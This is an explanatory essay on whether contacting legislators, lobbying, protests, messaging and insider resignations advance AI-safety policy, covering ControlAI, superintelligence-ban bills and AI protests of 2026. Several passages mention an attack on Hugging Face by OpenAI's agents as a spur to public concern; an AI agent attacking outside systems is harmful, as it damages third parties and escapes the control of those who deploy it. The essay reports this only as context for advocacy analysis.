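Anyone can contact a legislator, and field experiments show that a few calls from constituents can change votes on an obscure state bill. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI legislation. The main campaign to brief legislators about AI has won the support of more than a hundred British politicians and helped get bills introduced in two national legislatures, but neither bill has become law.

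A campaign can succeed at one step and fail at the next. A legislator's office may reply warmly to a letter that only an intern has read. A legislator may sign a statement about AI and never vote on the subject, or introduce a bill that nobody debates. Even a law may not reduce the risk. For example, requiring labels on AI-generated pictures would leave it unchanged.

### Calls and letters from constituents

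*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) describes an experiment run as part of a 2011 campaign for a Michigan law requiring every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole divided the state's legislators at random into four groups and aimed to have constituents call each legislator 0, 22, 33 or 65 times over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned local residents, described the bill and connected anyone willing to the legislator's office. On the final vote, legislators in the three groups assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those assigned none.

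Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from so few people that a handful of calls may be enough. However, *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post reviewing this research, notes that the groups were too small to reveal such differences reliably. The post also describes an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, where an average of three messages per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. Three messages have more effect there than they would elsewhere, because each legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

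The anti-bullying bill had little press coverage, and the parties hadn't taken clear positions on it. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-known and divisive issues, and AI is now both. A state bill about how developers report accidents might still resemble the Michigan case, but a federal ban on the most advanced AI does not. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do, perhaps 3,000 a week each, so 22 calls over two weeks would be less than 0.4% of the messages an office receives.

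*Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from the experiments to estimate that changing the result of a vote takes 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. Based on the value the writer assigns to volunteers' time, changing a result would cost about $58 million in Congress and $3.1 million in California. The model treats every message as equally useful, but the Michigan results hint that the first few calls to an office have most of the effect. If so, the total number of messages matters less than the number of offices that receive any.

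### Telling legislators what voters want

Legislators can also be wrong about what their voters want. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

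A later reanalysis concluded that the results had also spread to legislators with similar politics, which nearly doubled the estimated effect. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2016) withdrew that conclusion because of a coding error, but the original finding doesn't depend on the reanalysis.

An AI campaign could copy this method if it can pay for local polling, which most individuals can't afford. The method would help most where voters want stricter rules and their legislator doesn't know it. November's exit poll on AI can't identify those districts because it was national. Polling can also hurt a campaign, since a legislator who learns that local people mainly worry about their electricity bills has a reason to work on those instead.

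### Who gets a meeting?

In 2013 the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, about a bill to ban a chemical. The group told a random third of the offices about the donations and described the members to the rest as concerned constituents. Kalla and Broockman report the results in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

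| Who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone from the office | 56.7% | 51.6% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |

The last row represents about eight of 64 offices for donors and three of 127 for the other group. These counts are small, so donors' true advantage could be much smaller or larger than fivefold. The advantage is also only in access. Nine members of Congress cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in both groups, but nine is too few to show whether meeting somebody senior helped.

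Still, the result is fairly encouraging for an ordinary constituent. If the nurse in Ohio joins a small group that asks for a meeting about AI, the group has about an even chance of getting one, most likely with a junior staffer, though offices may be busier with AI now than they were with that chemical.

### Does a briefing persuade anyone?

Professional campaigners usually get to speak to more than the front-desk staff. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes the closest experiment to an AI safety briefing, which took place in a Southern state in 2016 and involved 81 legislators and 16 bills to help military veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some legislators in person on randomly chosen bills. A member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information.

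Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time without a briefing, 13.5% after a briefing from the campaigner, and 26.7% after one from the staff member. By chance, the staff member was assigned more favorable bills, and adjusting for that cuts the gain to about four percentage points. In three more experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information by email or post and asked them to tweet their support for education funding, which also had no effect.

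Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can persuade legislators, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. They also cite an experiment in which lobbying legislators' staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building.

AI briefings may work better than these results suggest. The lobbyists contacted each legislator only once or a few times, and many professionals say that lobbying depends on long relationships. Legislators also already knew what a veteran was, but many have never heard a serious explanation of how AI could cause human extinction, so a first briefing on AI has more to teach them.

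### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a nonprofit founded in Britain, campaigns to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at most intellectual work. Its staff approach politicians they have never met, brief them one to one about extinction risk and ask them to sign a public statement. It also offers the public an online tool for writing to legislators and journalists.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza with a colleague from Torchbearer Community, gives the fullest account of the results. Some ControlAI staff founded that group, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The writers disclose this and invite criticism. The counts below run to May 2026 and come largely from ControlAI.

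| Activity | Self-reported count |
|---|---|
| UK meetings since December 2024 | More than 160 |
| UK politicians who signed the statement | 125, of whom 93 sit at Westminster |
| Emails sent by UK supporters | More than 10,000 |
| Signatures credited to those emails | About 5–10 |
| US briefings, over about nine months | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices |
| Canadian lawmakers met, over about nine months | 100 |

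On these figures, one signature took 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If an email takes ten minutes, that is roughly 170 to 330 hours of volunteers' time. About three full-time staff did the UK briefings for 16 months, or around 60 hours for each of the other signatures. Briefings therefore seem to take less time per signature, although the comparison leaves out the rest of ControlAI's staff and any emails that helped to secure a meeting.

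About half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting, but there was no control group. Without a comparison, the veteran in the Southern state could have claimed success because legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned. Comparing those bills with others showed that he had probably achieved nothing. Politicians who agree to hear about extinction from a stranger may also be unusually open to the idea. On the other hand, when ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu in the US, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. It's hard to believe that 125 British politicians would have done so by now without being asked.

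The 125 signatories acknowledged the warnings about extinction, called superintelligence a danger to national and global security and urged the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. They did not call for a ban, and a Labour MP could sign while asking for nothing beyond the government's own policy, so it would be wrong to count all 125 as supporters of a ban.

Signatures may still help other legislators speak up. According to Common Dreams (2026), Texas congressman Greg Casar said in September that he had sometimes held back on AI for fear of sounding alarmist. Politicians with that fear may find it easier to join a list of 125 signatories than to start one.

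lgonza's post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Its signatures came in at about 94 a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law. But the writers chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so the comparison can't tell a donor how often this kind of work fails.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is the best example of letters to legislators helping to change policy. Launched in 2005, it got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about a climate law, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. The letters were not the only cause, because the campaign also had a coalition of over 100 organisations and a public that already accepted climate change. There were also about 20 times as many letters as emails from ControlAI's UK supporters.

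British ministers control most of Parliament's time for making laws, and ControlAI has had little contact with them. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza concedes in a post that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament. Still, ministers are the people who would have to adopt ControlAI's policy.

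### The British bill

Some of ControlAI's supporters have done more than sign the statement. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza's post appeared.

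In September Sobel introduced a much more ambitious bill. TIME reported that ControlAI had written it, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) confirms this. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with helping. The bill would ban developing superintelligence in the UK, restrict the systems that might lead to it and start Britain towards leading talks on an international agreement. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that no country could use a superintelligence as a weapon, because nobody would control it once it existed.

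Parliament hasn't passed the bill and is unlikely to. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without the government, very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and official support. MPs often propose them to draw attention to a subject. Sobel's bill has probably drawn some attention already, but it doesn't mean Britain is preparing to ban superintelligence.

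### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Sobel's bill was due. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would do three things:

- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI
- pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules
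- direct the US to seek international agreements against superintelligence

The regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency, MeriTalk reports. Sanders has also proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second is much broader than most people's idea of superintelligence, and a lawyer could argue that some existing models already meet it, so Congress would probably have to narrow it.

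TIME reported that ControlAI was consulted on the American bill, and Wired reported that ControlAI's US division had provided input. Neither report shows how much of the text changed as a result, or whether Sanders would have proposed a ban anyway. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek one. But he had been demanding a halt to new AI data centres since 2025, so ControlAI was dealing with someone who already favoured restricting AI.

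The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. In late November, Food & Water Watch was still urging members to sponsor and pass it through its petition, *Congress*. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

People who contact or brief legislators may find the next Congress friendlier. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a ban and a pause the day after her party won both chambers. But President Trump has called the risks of AI a hoax and could veto such a bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

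### The 99–1 vote

American campaigners won one important vote, though they were defending states' existing powers rather than seeking new ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill. If the moratorium had survived, New York might have been unable to enforce the RAISE Act.

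The margin makes the result look more certain than it was. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Democrats and their allies held 47 of the 100 seats, so if all of them opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mattered a great deal. She had agreed to a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she feared it would still weaken state protections for children and musicians.

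Constituents and AI safety groups objected to the moratorium, but so did people with much more influence over Republican senators. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, and seventeen Republican governors signed another. State officials stood to lose control over their own laws, and many conservatives disliked Washington taking that control from them. Calls to senators weren't randomly assigned, so there is no way to separate the public's contribution from everyone else's.

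I suspect pressure from constituents helped a little but didn't decide the vote. Blackburn's worries about musicians and children already had powerful advocates in Tennessee, so one more call to her office on the last weekend may have added nothing. A call several weeks earlier, when fewer senators had made up their minds, had a better chance of mattering.

The victory also says little about the chances of a ban, since blocking is easier than passing. A bill with an even chance in committee, in each chamber and with the president would become law only one time in 16:

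$$0.5^4 = \frac{1}{16}.$$

Blocking a bad clause doesn't settle the matter. Bowden notes in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* that Trump has renewed his calls to stop states from regulating AI.

### How much would a law have to achieve?

The estimate of $58 million for changing a vote in Congress happens to match NunoSempere's middle estimate for removing one basis point of existential risk. If both estimates were right, writing letters in support of a law that removes one basis point would do as much good per dollar as research. *Writing Your Representatives* favors spending the money on a federal version of the RAISE Act over more alignment research, but doesn't estimate what the research would achieve.

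A letter about a more ambitious law could be worth more even if it is less likely to decide whether the law passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporting law removes one basis point of risk, while a ban removes 300 but a letter is 100 times less likely to be decisive. The letter about the ban is then three times as valuable. If developers in other countries carry on and the ban removes only 30 basis points, the letter about the reporting law is more than three times as valuable as the one about the ban.

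The main weakness of a national ban is that it doesn't stop someone from developing superintelligence elsewhere. Supporters acknowledge this, including ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, who made the point to TIME. Both bills therefore call for international agreements. Casar argues that American limits would make such an agreement more likely, and that they would slow Chinese developers directly because Chinese models benefit from American technology. Cruz has responded to warnings about killer robots by saying that, if they are inevitable, he would rather they were American.

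The nurse in Ohio can choose a better time to contact her legislator than most people do. If her state legislature is about to vote on an AI bill that few people have noticed, she could ask 21 colleagues from her district to call their representative in the two weeks before the vote, which would come close to repeating the Michigan experiment. This would take her an evening or two. She would also need to know what the bill does, because calls can be just as persuasive when they support a useless law.

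## Do protests, public messages and insiders' warnings work?

Large peaceful protests have won votes for the causes behind them, and one study found they also changed how members of Congress voted. But that study covered rallies with hundreds of thousands of people, and the AI protests of 2026 drew a few hundred at most. Insiders' warnings may have done more. In September 2026, within days of a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, hundreds of people volunteered for PauseAI and members of Congress announced several proposals. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so it's hard to say how much of this response the researcher caused.

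### What rain reveals about protests

People protest about things they already care about, so a town with a big march might have voted differently from its neighbours even if everyone had stayed at home. Researchers can't assign protests at random, but rain lowers turnout in some places and not others almost at random. On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held more than 500 rallies, attended by 440,000 to 810,000 people in total. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compares US counties where it rained that day with counties that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry.

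Rain roughly halved attendance. In dry counties, an extra 0.082% of the population turned out to protest, and in the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives an extra 1.04% of the population voted Republican. If rain affected the vote only by keeping protesters at home, the number of Republican votes gained per extra protester was

$$\frac{1.04}{0.082} \approx 12.7.$$

One protester can add a dozen votes because protesters' work continues after the rally. Counties that stayed dry on the day of the rallies had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers a year later than rainy ones, and about twice as many people at the next year's rallies. Shortly before the election, people in dry districts were about six percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, compared with an average of 12%. Their representatives also cast about one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the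 24 votes that a conservative group scored.

The calculation assumes that rain affected elections only through the rallies. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, lists 194 ways this kind of assumption might fail, and argues that plausible side effects of the weather are often large enough to overturn published results. Madestam and colleagues checked for such effects. Rain on the day of the rallies didn't predict how counties had voted in 2008, and rain on the other dates they tried never had as large an effect, so something about that day probably mattered. But they concede that the weather may also have changed the press coverage directly, in which case a dozen votes per protester could be an overestimate. Gelman (2017) adds that neighbouring counties share their weather, so the study's 2,758 counties are equivalent to something more like five or ten independent observations. He still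 finds it plausible that protests work by mobilising activists who then go into politics.

Violent protests can backfire. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) used rainfall to estimate that the violent protests after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968 shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%. It also simulated that year's presidential election 10,000 times without the violence. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost the real election to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

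Counties near nonviolent civil rights protests moved 1.6 to 2.5% towards the Democrats. That estimate doesn't use rainfall, so it's weaker evidence that the protests caused the change. A movement may also have the public's attention only briefly. In Wasow's polling data, the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. Campaigners who want a law need to have a bill ready before public attention falls.

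### Dickens's review

Michael Dickens, who checked the estimate for Alex Bores's campaign, reviewed this research in *Do Protests Work*. He is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. He acknowledges that he would prefer this answer because he donated to PauseAI US in 2024.

He found five natural experiments and rejected one, on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Its researchers had tested nine periods with few or none of these protests, and in six of them rain still seemed to predict the vote. Either something other than the protests must have been affecting the results, or the estimates were less precise than they appeared. A study of the first Earth Day, in April 1970, passed the same kind of test. Counties where it rained that day had more birth defects about a decade later, presumably because smaller demonstrations weakened support for controlling pollution, while rain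 on other days had no such effect.

Dickens could combine only two studies, on the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March, to estimate the effect per protester. On average, when another 1% of the population protested, their side's share of the vote rose by 12 percentage points. Studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, so he added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The estimate fell to 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

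He also points out that all these protests were large, American and nationwide, and that their demands can't have been far outside the mainstream. He accepts another review's low confidence that protests change policy, saying that none of the natural experiments tested this. But the Tea Party study did look at how legislators voted, and it found a modest effect.

AI protests are much smaller than the Tea Party rallies, which drew an average of 0.16% of a county's population. In London, which has about nine million people, a march of the same relative size would need around 14,000. If each marcher had won Bores a dozen votes, 300 marchers in Manhattan would have brought him 3,600, about the margin he lost by, but a campaign couldn't count on that. The Tea Party's marchers spent the next year and a half recruiting and raising money for candidates who wanted their votes. AI protesters who go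 home and do nothing more will probably win far fewer than a dozen votes each.

### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Researchers call the more extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. Whether it helps depends partly on whose popularity researchers measure. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three experiments on causes including animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump. Tactics such as blocking traffic or damaging property made people identify less with the movement and therefore support its cause less.

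Moderate groups can still benefit. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes experiments in which people read fake newspaper articles about a protest movement, some of which included a radical group. In a British experiment with 485 people, the radicals' presence raised support for the moderates. In an American one with 455, it lowered support for the radicals. There is also some evidence from a real protest in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. A survey of 1,415 people before and after found that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth. The survey had no control group, so other news that fortnight may have contributed.

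These results are compatible if radicals make a moderate group look reasonable while making themselves, and sometimes the cause, less popular. But the moderate group benefits only if the public can tell the two apart. Most people in Britain already knew of Friends of the Earth, while few know the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group that has taken direct action against OpenAI. After somebody tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, both groups condemned the attack and denied that the suspect had ever been a member. PauseAI still came under scrutiny because he had been active on its online server, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

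Dickens recommends against violence whatever the research finds. The practical case against violence is also strong for a small movement that most people know little about.

### The AI protests of 2026

| Date | Place | Size | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | More than 300 | The heads of AI companies should publicly support a pause |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Dozens | A pause, a treaty limiting advanced AI, and resignations by AI company employees |
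| Around the start of October | A London hotel | Four | An end to the expansion of AI by companies such as Nvidia |
| Some time after July | London | Hundreds | A pause and tighter regulation |

The February march brought together people who had little in common except wanting AI development to slow down. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* quotes a speaker who listed safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity among their concerns. PauseAI (2026) saw public support from chief executives as a first step towards binding international regulation. Another London march followed the Hugging Face attack and other alarming incidents, but it still drew only hundreds of people, according to Yeni Şafak.

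In San Francisco the marchers went from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and then to City Hall, where they asked the city to declare a local AI emergency. One organiser was Michaël Trazzi, the TikTok creator who had disputed the figures for his videos. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports that the route passed a technology conference that had drawn about 43,000 people to the city. Some of them worked for companies the marchers wanted to influence, so a small protest may achieve more than its size suggests if it is held where such people can see it.

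Pull the Plug prefers disruption. It has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, according to a report carried by Formosa Deportiva. At the hotel, its members unfurled a banner and shouted at guests waiting to hear an Nvidia executive, until staff or guests wrestled them out. Another member had stood on a chair at a London AI conference in September and made a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram, but nobody knows whether any of the people who liked it did anything else.

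Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminal. The research on radical flanks supports him if people confuse Pull the Plug with PauseAI, which is quite possible because the two groups organised the February march together. Activists can also go to jail for direct action. Wynd Kaufmyn, believed to be the first anti-AI protester to do so, went to jail in August for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters.

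### Why data centres draw more opposition

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, have provoked a much larger reaction. More than 800 community groups in 49 US states oppose new ones. By one count, local opposition held up over $156 billion of construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity, has grown from 400 to 4,000.

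These groups also have an easier job than marchers in London, who give up a day to ask for something no single official can grant. Signing a petition takes a minute, and a town council can refuse planning permission by itself. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures was enough to stop a project.

Most of the residents object to the noise, the water use, the higher electricity bills or the ruined view. A developer can address those complaints by installing quieter fans, paying the water company or building in the next county. The data centre could still train the same AI. So a poll showing that people don't want a data centre nearby is poor evidence that they would support a pause.

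Opposition to data centres and campaigning for AI safety still overlap. Delays to construction may slow AI development if companies are short of computing power, and Fournes says data centres give the movement something physical to protest against. An AI safety campaigner could reasonably ask a local group to support testing of dangerous models as well. But many residents may feel they have won if the council offers them lower bills, even without any testing.

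### Which warnings make people act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues describe three psychological barriers to acting on warnings about extinction. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they can't connect the end of humanity to anything in their own lives. By contrast, a parent whose child spends every evening talking to a chatbot can easily see why that matters.

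In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Their index gave these scores:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

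The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the highest-scoring one. If so, the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were ready to act. The trial did measure action as well as opinions, and over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. But a signature is a small commitment, and people who sign because of AI's water use may want a different law from people who fear extinction.

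Campaigners also worry that talk about extinction distracts the public from problems AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about immediate harms. So a campaign can probably mention both without one reducing concern about the other.

Surveys are less encouraging about the long-term effect of warnings. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings about existential risk increased. The warnings may have bored people, or people may have got used to AI, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

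### Why talk about extinction anyway?

Some campaigners want to start with harms that people can see and broaden their demands later. Britain's Online Safety Act is their best precedent. Much of the pressure for it came after the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram. The Act ended up covering far more than such content, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But it expanded to cover other things that hurt people online, which doesn't show that a law about children and chatbots would expand to limit the training of superintelligence.

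The strongest reason for campaigners to talk about extinction is that it explains why they want a worldwide pause. If AI's main problem is lost jobs, a government can tax AI companies and retrain workers, and a worldwide pause looks absurdly excessive. A pause makes sense only to someone who thinks AI might kill everyone. Campaigners who believe this but talk only about jobs also risk losing people's trust, which Habryka feared advocacy could cause, because listeners may later discover their real reason.

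The right message also depends on what the campaign needs people to do. ControlAI talked to British politicians about extinction, and more than a hundred signed its statement. Social Change Lab tested ordinary adults, but a protest group mostly needs a few very committed ones. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10,000 people hear each message. A message about water persuades 1,000 of them to spend a minute signing a petition, about 17 hours of effort in total. A message about extinction persuades only ten, but each volunteers two hours a week for a year, more than 1,000 hours in total. The extinction message would then be better for recruiting volunteers, although the water message would better show a legislator how many voters care.

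Listeners also differ in what worries them about AI. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, handed out flyers at Brixton station in London after the summer's news. People told him about sloppy AI work in their offices and worse thinking in schools, and those who brought up AI killing everyone were mainly young. The nurse in Ohio could start with a hospital AI system her colleagues already distrust, then say openly that she is more afraid of systems nobody can control.

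### What can an employee do?

People who work at AI companies can see problems before the public does, and journalists and politicians are more likely to listen to them. They can object to a manager, sign a joint letter, report a danger to the authorities, or resign and explain why.

In July 2026, employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a letter lets people keep their jobs and shows that the concern isn't confined to one unhappy colleague. But a company can easily ignore a letter if the signatories carry on working as before. The Hugging Face attack happened in the same month, so any effect the letter had would be hard to isolate.

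Employees who report a specific danger have some legal protection. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced AI from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they need reasonable grounds to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

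A safety tester who finds that a model can help design a virus has a good chance of meeting that standard, but an engineer who thinks superintelligence is a terrible idea probably doesn't. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or the public among those who can receive a protected report. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law that would cover more people, including contractors. Employees who don't yet have such protection should consult a lawyer before speaking to a reporter.

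### What happened after Jacob Coxon resigned?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in early September and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His warning spread widely online. PauseAI had been getting about 100 volunteer sign-ups a week since the Hugging Face attack, double the earlier rate. In the week of Coxon's warning it got 681.

Congress reacted within days. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that on one Wednesday, Representative Ro Khanna called for a new regulator and shutdown switches for AI systems, Representative Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress, and Senator Chris Van Hollen urged talks with China. Amy Klobuchar was already working on a bill that would require developers to test models with government experts. Ted Cruz hoped to make progress on it with her,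 though a year earlier he had led the Senate campaign to stop states from regulating AI.

Other politicians attacked Coxon himself. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own. A divided Congress showed little sign of passing any of the proposals, and it had few working days left before the midterm elections.

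### Was it the warning or the attack?

Coxon's warning seems to have brought PauseAI more volunteers than the attack did. If about 50 people a week signed up before the attack and 100 after it, the attack added 50 a week. The week of his warning added another 581, more than ten times as many. But PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which probably brought in some of the volunteers.

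The attack may also have made people readier to believe him. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who took part in the hotel protest, joined Pull the Plug after hearing about both the attack and his warning. If the warning's effect depended on the circumstances, nobody can say what share of the response was due to the warning alone. Earlier resignations suggest that the circumstances mattered. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and Congress didn't respond with anything like September's burst of proposals.

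Some of Congress's activity plainly had other causes. Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence bill before Coxon's warning. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had met their party's House leader the week before to discuss a committee on AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI specifically about the Hugging Face attack.

A week after the burst of proposals, ten members of the House, including three Republicans, urged their leaders to pass AI legislation. Common Dreams reports that they called the attack a turning point. Their organiser, Don Beyer, mentioned both the cyberattacks and warnings from people in the industry. Valerie Foushee, one of the ten, had narrowly won her primary with Public First's help, but her signature doesn't show that the money changed her views.

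The attack probably persuaded several legislators to act before Coxon said anything, and his warning made the subject urgent for many more. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, thought most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. If he was right, that helps explain why one resignation had such an effect, and is a reason to expect the next one to have less.

### Should a worried employee resign?

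Marchers in San Francisco wanted employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. An employee who quits stops helping the company build more powerful AI and may draw attention to the danger. But they also lose access to internal information and the chance to argue against a release.

Suppose a safety researcher who stays has a 2% chance each year of getting a dangerous release delayed. Over three years the chance is

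$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 6\%.$$

If a replacement would achieve half as much, staying adds about three percentage points to the chance of the delay. Suppose that resigning publicly adds half a point to the chance of a good safety law. Resigning is then better only if the law is worth more than six times as much as the delay. These numbers are invented, and an employee would have to estimate the real ones. The 2% should be much lower if managers never listen, and the half point should be lower if five recent leavers have already said the same thing.

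An employee whose work mainly makes models more capable has a stronger reason to leave, because staying may do harm. When safety staff leave, the loss is greater if the company replaces them with people who worry less about AI risk. After enough resignations, there may be nobody left in release meetings who wants to delay a release.

There is some evidence that employees can influence a company's leaders without leaving. OpenAI's president withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after staff protested the group's campaign against Bores. The staff had power partly because the company still needed them. Cancelling a political donation is a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than delaying a product, so this doesn't show that staff could stop a release.

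Resigning can also push a company to change. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its demand for such agreements after the press reported on them. Resigning doesn't have to end a safety career either. Leike continued his alignment research at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

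An employee can resign from a job only once, so unless the danger is immediate, it makes sense to try other options first, such as continuing to object from inside. Someone whose shares are about to vest can easily find a reason to stay another year, so it helps to decide in advance what would justify resigning, such as the release of a model that had failed a particular safety test, and to tell a trusted friend.

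## What should come first, and why do strategists disagree?

Most strategists with different priorities agree that advanced AI could kill everyone. They disagree about how soon it will arrive, how hard it will be to align, whether governments will act sensibly and how much would be lost by delaying it. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, sorted them into two camps: those who believe superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first, and those who believe nobody should race to build it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this split counterproductive. The split also leaves out people who want a treaty but would fund safety research in case there isn't one.

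### Stop until alignment is ready

MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI want governments to stop the development of superintelligence because they don't expect anyone to know how to align it in time. The best-known version of this argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who disagrees with them, describes their proposal in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He says they want a worldwide treaty, with no end date, banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Even so, they seem to want someone to build superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped work out how to do it safely.

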